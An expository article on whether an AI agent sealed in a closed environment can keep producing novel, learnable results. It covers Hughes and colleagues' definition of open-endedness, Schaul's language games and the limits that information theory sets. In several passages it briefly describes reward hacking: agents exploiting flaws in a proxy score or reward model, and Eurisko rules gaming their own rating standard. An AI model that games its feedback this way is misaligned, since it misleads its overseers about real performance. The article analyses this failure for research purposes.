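# Can a capable AI agent produce open-endedness inside a closed environment?

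## What do "open-ended" and "closed" mean?

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. A closed system receives nothing from outside once it is running. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Tom Schaul (2024) of Google DeepMind asked, "In principle, how can a closed system produce open-ended improvement?" He meant an AI agent that learns only from what happens inside its own system, and he compared it to a circle of philosophers who debate for thousands of years without going out to observe the world. Whether such a circle would keep discovering things or begin to repeat itself depends a good deal on what "open-ended" and "closed" mean, and researchers have used "open-ended" loosely.

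"Open-ended" came into AI largely from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computer models. Its researchers wanted simulated evolution to keep producing new forms, as natural evolution does, but most of their programs settled into a fixed state or a cycle. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) traced an earlier use to a 1969 argument that a machine could keep imitating the human intellect only if it too could keep learning. They counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the term "open-ended learning", but found very few attempts to define it.

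In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on what the agent has seen and done so far. The environment is what the agent observes and acts on, such as a board game or a simulated landscape. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, a number that rates how well it is doing, and a training algorithm gradually changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A neural network usually computes the policy, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Because the agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, the agent produces some of its own training data.

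In self-play, the agent's opponents or tasks come from copies or other roles of the agent itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. A language model, by contrast, starts with human writing. It is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and developers pretrain it by fitting it to a huge collection of such writing, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can then answer questions, write programs and, with some software around it, act as an agent.

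### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of "open-ended". A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which can be policies, proofs, programs, texts or anything else that someone can examine. An observer O looks at the artifacts as they come and keeps a statistical model of them. After seeing t artifacts, O can use the model to predict any later one. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off O's prediction of artifact T is at that point, so a high loss means a big surprise.

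The system is open-ended for O if it meets two conditions. Novelty is the condition that

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer's model is frozen at any moment, every future artifact is eventually followed by another that the frozen model predicts even worse. The E stands for the expected value, an average over whatever is random in the system. Each artifact doesn't have to be more surprising than the last, and there can be long dull stretches, as long as a bigger surprise always comes later.

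Learnability is the condition that

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed, and the observer predicts it better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it.

In a simple example that meets both conditions, the loss is T − t, where t is the position of the last artifact seen and T is the position of the one to predict. An observer who has seen two artifacts predicts the fifth with a loss of 3 and the ninth with a loss of 7, so later artifacts are harder to predict. After the observer has seen four, those losses fall to 1 and 5. However long the observer studies, artifacts far enough ahead remain hard to predict, but each new one it sees lowers the loss on those still to come. Hughes and colleagues give a more familiar example, a student reading a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find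 Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes those that build on it easier to predict.

The loss determines which features of an artifact count, so the definition has no separate term for how interesting the artifact is. The student, for example, ignores a paper's typeface and attends to its method. The observer must choose the loss beforehand, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could throw the artifacts away, invent a fascinating series of its own and credit the system with it.

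Two imaginary television sets show what each condition keeps out. Suppose a set displays nothing but uniform random noise. The observer can learn something at first, namely that every value is equally likely. Once the model has that right, nothing remains to discover. No one can foretell the next frame dot by dot, of course, but that uncertainty is mere chance, and the expectation averages it out. So the noisy television is learnable and soon ceases to be novel. (Taken to the letter, the novelty condition fails from the first frame, because all the frames come from one distribution and a frozen model does equally well on every one of them.)

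If someone with a remote control occasionally switches the television to a random new distribution, each switch may surprise the observer. But the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so a longer history does not in general lower the loss. This television is novel but not learnable. The two television examples show that the simplest ways for a machine to be endlessly unpredictable don't count as open-ended. This matters especially for a closed system, because any computer can produce noise without outside help.

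Learnability as written is strict, because every additional artifact must improve the prediction of every later one. A single misleading artifact in a long series would violate it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a milder version, in which the probability that more history fails to lower the loss stays below some small number δ. They also restate the definition of open-endedness in terms of compression. An artifact is then novel if, given a fixed history, the observer needs a longer code to store it than any earlier artifact needed, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the code. They conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

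### Who watches, and for how long

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the observer, as Go illustrates. Here the artifacts are the successive policies that a program passes through in training. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, came to play moves that human professionals would hardly ever have chosen, and it beat the best of them with those moves. Its policies were learnable for experts, who could study the moves and improve their results against the program. They also remained novel to experts, because later policies still beat players who had learned from earlier ones.

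Suppose instead that the observer is an oracle who knows the Nash strategy for Go, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, and who predicts how often each AlphaZero policy will win against it. No policy surprises the oracle, so for the oracle AlphaZero is never novel and therefore not open-ended. For an average amateur, AlphaZero becomes novel early in training but at some point stops being learnable, because the amateur cannot work out how to play better by looking at a superhuman and very strange style. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system is open-ended only for as long as its observer can learn something new from it.

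"This program is open-ended" is an incomplete statement without a named observer, like "this book is difficult". Hughes and colleagues argue that the verdict becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. One can score people's predictions of a system's next products, use a language model as the judge, or train a statistical learner on the products and track its losses. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. They would if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours shorter ones. No person or existing machine predicts this way, so in practice the observer has to be named. For questions about the usefulness and safety of AI, the natural choice is a human being.

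Any real observer watches a system only up to some time τ. A system that meets both conditions for all artifacts up to τ is *finitely* open-ended with time horizon τ, and one that meets them however large τ is is *infinitely* open-ended. By this definition, AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had a time horizon of about one month of training, after which novelty began to level off. Observers may care only that a system surprises and teaches them for a month or a decade, whether or not it would do so forever.

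A process can also stop being open-ended because of the observer. Suppose someone reads a fixed copy of Wikipedia in an order that makes each article harder than those before it, but easier for having read them. The copy is open-ended for that reader until their memory fills up. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder again, and learnability is lost although the text has not changed. If they read only about elliptic curve cryptography, the process stops sooner, because they come to understand every article and novelty runs out. A large enough store of existing knowledge can therefore seem open-ended to a person with limited memory. This point comes up again with language models.

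The definition allows a system to be its own observer. An agent might make a series of discoveries, each of which surprises it and makes later ones easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a person having successive "Eureka" moments, each building on the last. They call such an observer a *proxy observer* when its judgements feed back into the system and steer what it does next, because it is then no longer outside the system. Self-play is the clearest example. AlphaGo observes its own policy in the role of opponent, a search through possible moves finds something the policy did not predict, and training adjusts the policy to account for it.

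An inside observer's judgment that a process keeps producing new things is weaker evidence than it seems. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), drawing on earlier work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a short fixed program that computes each new state from the last one plus the output of a pseudorandom generator, a routine whose results look random but follow from a simple rule. The states may seem forever new to an observer inside the process, but an outside observer who knew the program and its starting value could work out the whole history in advance. If an agent finds its own products surprising, that shows they exceed its current model of them, but not that anyone else would learn anything from them.

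### A looser definition, and a doubt about measuring

Sigaud and colleagues had proposed a simpler test a year earlier, which also depends on an observer. The observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later generate a token that is new to the observer. A token can be anything, such as an observation, a goal, or a reward function. Because there must always be another new token to come, the definition implies an infinite time horizon and an unbounded number of distinct tokens.

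This definition has no condition on learning, and it admits trivial cases, as its proposers were the first to point out. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on qualifies. So does a robot that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum but never reach it. The proposers suggest either a more demanding observer, who accepts only "substantially" new tokens, or a requirement for a stream of new *kinds* of goal, with new goals within each kind. They concede that even these kinds could be trivial. The definition of Hughes and colleagues handles the counting agent more simply, because an observer whose model can learn the rule "add one" soon predicts every later goal, so the goals stop being novel.

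In the older proposal, Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge more openly that nobody can wait forever to see whether an agent keeps producing new goals. They suggest plotting the number of new goals against time and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it flattens towards a constant. Over a run of realistic length, these two kinds of curve can be very hard to tell apart, so no experiment can establish that a system is open-ended unless the claim includes a time horizon.

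The artificial-life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham have a more basic doubt about whether open-endedness is suited to measurement at all. The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarises one of their studies, on a simulated chemistry in which programs evolve to resist parasites. They began with a measure of evolutionary activity that would suit any system, then used measures designed for this one to analyse some of the innovations that had appeared. They argued that studying any open-ended system will require measures specific to it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees with them that researchers should examine the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not simply try to quantify it.

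Hughes and colleagues reject the doubt outright, but fixing the observer leaves a conflict unresolved. Their definition needs a loss that someone chose before seeing the system, whereas Stepney and Hickinbotham devised some of their measures after seeing what it had done. An inventive system may well produce something whose importance no earlier measure would register, and an observer with a fixed loss would then miss it. The formal definition is therefore better at ruling out false cases, such as noise or counting, than at recognising every true one. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that there is no consensus on a standard quantitative measure.

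### What makes a system closed

Schaul defines a closed system as one with "no inputs, no outputs". The system contains an agent whose own inputs and outputs connect only to the rest of the system. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. The observer can watch the agent or test a copy of it, but the results never enter the system. If the agent's performance, as measured by the observer, keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and observer together an improvement process.

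Whether a system is closed depends on where we draw its boundary. A Go program receives its opponent's moves as input, so the program alone is not closed, but a system that includes the program, a copy of itself as the opponent, the board and the rules is closed. A simulated world with an agent in it is closed if nobody adds anything to it during the run. If an agent can search the web, any closed system that contains the agent must also include the web and the people who write it.

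The observer's judgment cannot enter a closed system, so the agent must rely on proxy feedback from inside it, such as a score, a reward function or a critic. Schaul's conditions for improvement in a closed system concern the quality of this feedback, the breadth of the agent's experience and the amount of computing power. He cites Hughes and colleagues but uses "open-ended" slightly differently, to describe improvement without limit on the observer's measure of performance. Their definition does not mention performance. A system could keep producing artifacts that a mathematician finds novel and learnable without ever getting nearer to the one theorem the mathematician cares about. It would meet their definition, but it would not show the "open-ended improvement" that Schaul asks about.

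Closure in this sense depends only on what enters the environment during the run, not on how much was there at the start. Experiments described as closed differ enormously in how much they start with. The literature has no agreed scale for this, so the four degrees in the following table are a working classification.

| Degree of closure | What is inside at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No human data and no input | The rules of a game and an untrained network | AlphaZero |
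| No human data, but a rich simulator or a program interpreter | A large space of possible tasks, or a means of running any program the agent writes | AdA |
| A pretrained model, sealed off afterwards | Whatever the model retained from human writing | A language model that trains on its own output |
| A sealed model with a fixed library | The model plus documents, theorems or tools that nobody updates | Close to Schaul's imagined mathematician |

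Even the simplest of these includes something people designed. People invented Go, and Hughes and colleagues think this is largely why people find a Go program's discoveries novel and learnable. The rules also keep the search manageable. A simulator includes more human design. AdA's world offered about 25 billion task variants, but its designers had decided what kinds of objects and goals could occur in it. A program interpreter is less confining because it executes whatever the agent can write, and its output reliably shows what the program did. It is a simple verifier, a component that checks an answer without making the kind of mistake that a critic relying on judgment might make.

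Schaul's imagined mathematician is an example of a fixed library. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. Its environment contains Lean (a program that checks formal proofs), a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures, and a list of lemmas (auxiliary results) that starts empty. Nothing enters from outside after the start. The agent earns one point for each verified new proof of a statement in the collection, and it may add lemmas to the list and reuse them. The outside observer cares only whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, has been found yet. Schaul warns that the example is a favorable one, since mathematics has a trustworthy verifier and most subjects do not.

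Pretraining makes a much bigger difference than a library does. A language model sealed off after pretraining still contains compressed information about the outside world, including facts, methods, arguments and what people find worth pursuing. This last kind is valuable to an agent that must choose its own tasks, and AlphaZero had nothing like it. Schaul notes that methods which start from scratch can reach mastery, while language models start with broad competence but may learn less efficiently beyond it.

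It also makes novelty harder to judge. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with a fixed training set is not open-ended for any observer who can model that set. As with the noisy television, once the observer has learned the distribution, there is nothing more to learn. They allow a possible exception, because a model's output also depends on its context, the text it is currently working on. A context that keeps changing might let the model recombine what it has learned without end, given some external measure of whether the results are valid. Most people cannot model the training set, however, so they are in much the same position with a language model as the reader was with Wikipedia. AlphaZero had no human games in its training, so a move that no professional has seen cannot have been copied from one. But when a sealed language model produces an idea that is new to its readers, they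 have to find out whether someone else had already published it.

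## Does superhuman AI need open-endedness, and could a closed system supply it?

Hughes and colleagues proposed their definition of open-endedness to support the claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must be open-ended. Schaul, who co-wrote that paper, argued separately later that year that an agent in a closed system could in principle master any capability its observer wants. If both claims are correct, sealing an agent off would not in itself stop it from becoming superhuman.

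### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues use "superhuman intelligence" to mean a system that does better than any human at a wide range of tasks. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it is superhuman at only one. They argue that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes people across a wide range of tasks must be capable of such invention too.

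Hughes and colleagues then argue that developers won't get this ability simply by training models on larger collections of human text. Like the noisy television, such a model stops being novel once an observer has learned the distribution of its training data, and the model's success shows that the distribution can be learned. They accept the objection that the distribution isn't really fixed, since developers retrain their models from time to time, partly on data from the models' conversations with people. They say this supports their argument, because a model that gets new data through its own activity is already moving toward what they recommend.

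They also make a larger concession, that anyone who builds an ASI will have trained it on a finite amount of data, which someone could in principle have collected beforehand. They claim only that nobody is likely to do this efficiently, because open-endedness is "experiential". To keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from, a system has to adjust to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. A static dataset could teach this skill only if it contained many detailed records of how ideas and inventions developed, and people seldom keep such records.

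This is also why they want an ASI to create, refute and refine its own knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Their model is the scientific method, in which people make a hypothesis, try to falsify it by experiment, and add what they learn to existing knowledge. A system could produce hypotheses forever, but with no evidence to test them against, it wouldn't find out which are false.

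### Could a superhuman system stand still?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of ASI alone, because that definition concerns how well a system performs at a given time, while open-endedness concerns a whole sequence of products. Suppose developers freeze a system once it becomes better than every person at medicine, engineering, law and many other things. It will still be superhuman afterwards, just as the final version of AlphaGo can beat professionals without further training. The finished system need not be open-ended, even though its training may well have been for a time. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about AI-generating algorithms, which are programs that automatically learn how to build a general AI. They note that if such a program aimed to pass a Turing test, it need not produce anything new after passing.

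A defender can reply that the wide range of tasks includes research, and that a system that only repeats known physics is not better at physics than every physicist. This is a good reply, but the conclusion then depends on the added premise that invention is one of the tasks. The reply also supports only finite open-endedness, because to outdo every individual scientist, a system would have to keep surprising and teaching its observers for longer than a scientist's career, but not forever.

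The finite version is also easier to defend on physical grounds. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* argues that every physical system is finite, so no individual system can be an unlimited source of novelty. Either nothing real is an unlimited source, or the novelty comes from outside the individual system. This objection does not apply to an ASI with a time horizon of a century.

A more demanding definition of ASI strengthens the case that it needs open-endedness. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Such organizations include laboratories and universities, which replace their members and keep making discoveries for generations. A system that stopped making discoveries would eventually fall behind them.

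What the developers freeze also matters. A model with fixed weights can still keep notes, read them later and build on them, so its output may change over time. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which adopts the definition of Hughes and colleagues, places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with memory-augmented language models in between. A truly static ASI would also lack lasting memory, so it would start every research project from the same point, and somebody else would have to carry the results from one project to the next.

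Open-endedness is not enough for superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo, for example, was open-ended for human experts but could only play Go. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe an argument by Genewein and co-authors that a suitable open-ended search would lead to progressively stronger *general* performance. To be suitable, the search has to cover more than one narrow domain.

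Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from scaling up models on passively collected data would soon level off. They pointed to planning tasks, on which the language models of the time often failed to find new and correct solutions. This evidence is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an external force, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with machine-checked proofs. But these results don't show that passive data was enough. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may get past a shortage of good data by training on what models generate as they interact with simulations and the real world, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommended in 2024.

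### Three conditions for learning in a closed system

Schaul argues that an ASI in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and aligned with what the observer wants, its experience covers a broad enough range of situations, and it has enough capacity and computing power. He calls these conditions necessary, but his main claim is that together they are also sufficient. He does not prove this, but generalizes largely from past successes in reinforcement learning, where fairly simple algorithms have solved very hard problems once they had enough experience and computation.

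The observer's judgment can't enter a closed system, so the agent has to learn from a proxy that the designers built in, such as a score. The feedback from this proxy can't be too rare, noisy or late for the agent to learn from. The proxy also has to stay aligned with the observer's purpose as the agent gets better at maximizing it. Designers often fail at this, and the agent exploits a flaw in the score.

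Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behavior, but it has no similar way to correct the feedback itself. Suppose that Schaul's circle of philosophers agrees at the outset that an argument is good if most of the circle applauds it. A philosopher who argues badly gets no applause and changes his style. But if the circle starts to applaud obscurity, he will learn to be obscure, and his arguments will get worse as he gets better at winning applause. Someone might propose a different test of a good argument, but the circle would judge that proposal by applause too.

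Eurisko, an early program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, revised its own standards. It used rules of thumb to decide what was worth pursuing and applied those rules to one another. According to Cao and Yang, some of the rules gained credit by exploiting the standard that was supposed to rate them. Cao and Yang recommend that designers recalibrate any stand-in for the true goal whenever real outcomes become known. In a closed system, this is possible only if the real outcomes occur inside it.

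A critic that ranks every pair of answers correctly may still be of little use if the agent never tries the best answer. Since the agent learns from the results of its own behavior, it can easily drift into a narrow range of situations, and it has no information about which ones the observer will test. A program can be open-ended for human experts and still have large gaps in what it has learned. Hughes and colleagues give an example from Go, where other researchers found strategies that beat superhuman programs modeled on AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

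### How a loop narrows, and what it costs

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, turn these concerns into a mathematical model. In each round, an AI model generates candidates, such as proofs, and a verifier accepts or rejects them. The system stores the accepted candidates, and a training step makes the model more likely to generate things like them. Let Qₜ(x) be the probability that the model generates candidate x in round t. In the simplest version,

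Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x) · exp(η sₜ(x)) / Zₜ,

where sₜ(x) is 1 if x is in the store and 0 if it isn't, η is the strength of the training step, and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each round multiplies the odds of a stored candidate against an undiscovered one by exp(η). With η = 0.1, a hundred rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000. The model can thus lock onto its early successes and never find other valid results that it could have produced at the start.

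Designers can prevent this by pulling every update back toward a fixed base distribution, such as the original pretrained model's. They can put this distribution into the system before sealing it, so the remedy needs no outside input. It keeps undiscovered results possible, but it cannot introduce any that the model had no chance of producing to begin with. To introduce those, Avestimehr and colleagues suggest mutation, new combinations, broader exploration or human guidance, and only human guidance would require opening the system.

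An imperfect verifier causes more trouble as new valid results become rarer. Suppose the model generates a million candidates per round, half of them invalid, and the verifier wrongly accepts one invalid candidate in a thousand. About 500 errors then enter the store each round. These errors matter little while one candidate in a hundred is new and valid, because the store also gains about 10,000 discoveries. Once the easy results are gone and only one candidate in 10,000 is new and valid, the store gains about 100 discoveries along with the same 500 errors, so most of what it adds is wrong.

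Each new discovery also takes more computation than the last, even with a perfect verifier. If the probabilities of finding ever rarer results fall off as a power law with an exponent α greater than 1, the computation needed to find D distinct results grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, twice as many discoveries take four times as much computation. Schaul sets such limits aside because computing power keeps growing, so a shortage may be temporary. This is reasonable for the world at large, but a sealed system has only the computers it started with unless someone outside adds more.

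Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the loop will almost surely find everything in a finite domain. This supports Schaul's claim about mastering a given capability. It gives less support to open-ended improvement, because an agent that has found everything in the domain has nothing left to discover there.

### The sealed mathematician

Schaul's imagined mathematician uses Lean as a nearly perfect verifier and earns a point for each new proof of a statement in its fixed collection. At first it can prove only the easier statements. For a harder one, it breaks the proof into steps, states some of them as lemmas, and adds these to its list. With practice, it learns to write lemmas that are useful in more than one proof. Later proofs become shorter, and the agent can prove more of the collection, including theorems that were once too difficult. In Schaul's story, the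 agent eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the satisfied observer stops the system.

The story is coherent, but each of his conditions relies on an unstated assumption. Lean ensures that a proof is correct, but the reward doesn't reflect the proof's importance. If a slightly different proof of an easy theorem counts as new, the agent can collect points indefinitely without attempting anything hard. It might also become very good at algebra and seldom explore the parts of number theory that a proof of the hypothesis would need. The hypothesis could also be false or unprovable from the available axioms, or its shortest proof could be too long for the agent's computers.

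The observer's score in this example stays at 0 until the proof appears, then jumps to 1. The agent's own performance may rise steadily before then, but the observer's score doesn't. The example therefore shows how a closed system might reach a very difficult goal, but not how it might improve without end.

Cao and Yang raise a deeper difficulty, which they call the verifier gap. Great advances often consist of a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, whose value becomes clear only through the theories later built on it. Lean can check a proof that uses a new definition, but not whether the definition is worth keeping. Cao and Yang propose two tests for a new concept. It should shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it should let the system solve some problems that it could not solve before with the same amount of searching.

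The sealed mathematician could apply both tests to its own lemmas, so it has some way of telling useful ideas from useless ones. The tests fail when a concept matters mainly for questions that the agent can't yet formulate. Human science gets around this partly because many researchers follow their curiosity and keep working on ideas that seem useless, and Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need a similar population of explorers. Such a population could live inside a closed system, so their objection applies more to a fixed standard of evaluation, which an open system can also have, than to closure itself. They also assert that no current system could come up with the concept of number without having been exposed to mathematics, but they report no experiment testing this.

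### Socratic learning and language games

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, and Schaul is mainly interested in these. He considers an agent that improves by learning from its own outputs, which can directly serve as new inputs. When the inputs and outputs are language, he calls the process Socratic learning, after Socrates's way of refining ideas by questioning people. In Schaul's circle of philosophers, one member acts as spokesperson so the observer has a single agent to evaluate.

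Language suits this kind of learning because it can express a vast range of human thought, both concrete and abstract. People can also use language to extend it, as they did when they developed formal mathematics and programming languages. Schaul cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the view that thinking may not require grounding in the senses. If that view is wrong, Socratic learning may achieve less than Schaul expects.

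He thinks the available training signals all fall short. Predicting the next word of existing text ties a model to real data, but it is a poor measure of whether the model's answers are useful and gives no guidance beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but a system that keeps receiving them isn't closed. Developers can train a second model to imitate the ratings and include it in the closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's errors, particularly when the agent produces things unlike anything people rated.

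Schaul therefore proposes that the agent learn by playing *language games*, a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible as a computer program, by which one or more players exchange language and each receive a numerical score at the end. For instance, two copies of a model might negotiate over how to divide some goods, with each copy's score being the value of the goods it gets. Designers can use the game to generate as much conversation as they want, and every round produces a score, so the game supplies both data and feedback.

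Schaul wants the agent to play many games, because a single game would probably lead to narrow skills. Writing a reliable scoring rule for each of many small games is also easier than writing one rule that captures everything the observer wants. In his proposal, a "meta-critic" decides which games are worth playing. It can let the agent play a game for a while, check what the agent learned, and drop the game if the results are bad, so it doesn't have to judge every sentence.

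This makes the feedback problem easier but doesn't remove it. The meta-critic is a stand-in for the observer, and if it selects the wrong games, nothing inside the system will correct it. Schaul suggests that a set of sample tasks could guide the choice of games, but in a closed system those tasks would stay fixed while the agent kept learning. He also says that people who actually build an ASI should keep checking the process and probably intervene in it, which would mean opening the system.

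*Playpen* (2025) puts part of the idea into practice by having language models play dialogue games without human players and using the outcome of each game as the training signal. Of the three training methods compared, imitation learning made models better at new instances of the games but worse at other skills. The coverage condition concerns this sort of narrowing, which appeared even though the score was well defined. How such training works out over many rounds is a question for experiments on language models that set their own tasks.

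### When the agent invents its own games

An agent may exhaust any fixed set of games. Since a game is a program, a language model can write new ones. Schaul expects an agent to begin with small variations on familiar games, then combine them, and eventually invent games from scratch. The agent could also decide which game to play and when to switch. It would then be playing a larger game, whose aim is to improve itself by inventing and playing other games.

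Schaul admits that this larger game "lacks the well-defined feedback mechanism of the inner language games". There is no agreed way to score the invention of a good game, as there is to score a negotiation. One candidate score is learning progress, or how quickly the agent improves at a game. Rewarding learning progress would steer the agent away from games that are too easy or impossible. But an agent could also make steady progress at memorizing longer and longer lists of random words, which an outside observer wouldn't care about. Schaul leaves open whether a measure like learning progress could keep the agent's games both varied and aligned with the observer's purpose.

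This gap is serious because inventing new games is supposed to make the process open-ended. With a fixed set of games, the designers have decided in advance what counts as success. An agent that invents its own games escapes that limit but loses the reliable scores that made the fixed games attractive. Schaul's argument that a closed system *can* improve without end is therefore conditional, and he has no method for meeting the condition outside fields such as mathematics.

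He then considers letting the agent modify its own inner workings. In principle, this can only raise the limit on what the agent can achieve, since it could always restore the parts it changed to their old values. But it would need reliable feedback to know when to do so.

### Where the two papers differ

Both papers treat open-ended improvement as central to ASI and hold that an agent has to generate its own experience because human data will not be enough. Both also rely on an observer outside the system and warn that a system can keep developing in directions that people don't want or can't follow.

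They disagree most clearly about the observer. Hughes and colleagues want the system to adapt to an observer's changing beliefs, but a closed system gets no information about what the observer now believes. At best it can contain a model of the observer from before it was closed. A language model could serve this purpose, since it contains a great deal of information about what people find interesting, but it would slowly go out of date. The system could then stop being open-ended for a particular person, who might no longer be able to follow what it produces, and the system couldn't detect this.

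The two positions are closer on evidence than they seem. Hughes and colleagues call for a source of evidence but don't say that it must be outside the system. AlphaGo, which they count as open-ended, got its evidence from the results of its own games. A proof checker or a simulator can also supply evidence inside a closed system. But Hughes and colleagues also suggest that future systems could use the internet as an environment and keep humans in the loop, and such systems would no longer be closed. The two papers can both be right for questions about mathematics or games, but for questions about the outside world, an agent in a closed system has only the evidence that its designers put in.

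They also make different kinds of claims. The joint paper says that ASI needs open-endedness and that combining language models with open-ended algorithms is the fastest way to get there. Schaul considers only what is possible in principle and deliberately ignores whether anyone could do it soon. One could accept his argument and still think an open system would get there much faster.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) calls for an environment from which an agent can keep acquiring *useful* information, so that better performance always requires learning more. Unlimited rewards or an infinite set of possible actions are not enough. By this standard, a closed system would need to contain something the agent could study indefinitely and keep using to improve its performance.

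Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, adopt Schaul's language games but reject his closed system. They argue that a model that keeps training on its own selected outputs risks a "data reproduction trap", in which each round's data is almost the same as the last and the model only recombines what it knows. They want games with changing roles, several kinds of reward and evolving rules, and would eventually include people all over the world as players.

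Under Wen and colleagues' formal criterion, a system escapes the trap if the distribution of its data keeps changing by more than some minimum amount on average. This doesn't quite capture what they want, because the television with a remote control would meet the criterion. Every switch to a random channel changes the distribution, but no one could learn anything from the sequence. The changes also have to build on each other, and Wen and colleagues give no measure of whether they do.

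Their first three remedies don't require an open system either. A sealed group of agents could swap roles, use many scoring rules and rewrite the rules of their games, much as Schaul imagined. People would add knowledge of a changing world and judgment that the system's own critics can't replace. Wen and colleagues also discuss the view that even this would not be enough, because superhuman intelligence needs a body that acts in the physical world. They reply that language and physical experience can complement each other, and they point to mathematics, where people make discoveries by reasoning with symbols alone.

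## Can computation alone create new information?

A closed system can only process what it already contains, and two standard results in information theory seem to rule out gaining information by processing alone. If that is right, Schaul's philosophers could debate forever and would only restate what they knew at the start.

### Two limits on processing

The first result comes from Claude Shannon's theory, which measures information by uncertainty. An outcome x with probability P(x) carries log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain outcome carries none. The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average number of bits its outcomes carry. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces our uncertainty about another quantity W.

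Suppose W is a car's number plate, X is a blurred photograph of it, and Y is the picture that an editing program makes from the photograph. Y depends on W only through X, and in any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The edited picture can't contain more information about the plate than the photograph did, however good the editing program is. Deterministic processing, which always gives the same output for the same input, also can't raise the entropy, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any function f.

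The second result doesn't use probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can compute them. A million digits from rolls of a die almost certainly have no description much shorter than a direct record of the rolls. If a program for a function f processes x, then

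K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The bound holds because we can always print f(x) by joining two programs, one that prints x and one that applies f to it. The constant covers the cost of joining them.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) applies these limits to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's inputs were the rules of a game and a training algorithm, both short. Its random choices could come from a pseudorandom generator with a short starting value. The Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network is then no more than the combined length of these ingredients, plus a few bits to specify when training stops. By Shannon's measure, a program that discovers the best way to play chess gains zero bits, because the rules leave no uncertainty about what it is. Yet the trained network takes up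 megabytes and plays better than any human.

The size of AlphaZero's trained network is, by itself, weak evidence that computation created new information, because an untrained network with random weights takes up just as much space and can be reproduced from a short seed. AlphaZero's skill is stronger evidence, because the untrained network lacks it and nobody could have learned it just by reading the rules.

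The same argument seems to apply to a sealed language model that trains on its own writing. Computers normally use a pseudorandom generator to sample the model's words, so the whole process is determined by the model, its prompts and the seed. By either measure, the new text adds almost no information to these inputs.

### An observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues reply that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone by running minimax, a short program that plays out every possible continuation of a game and works backward from the results to the best move. No real computer could finish that calculation, so for a real observer the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialized chips.

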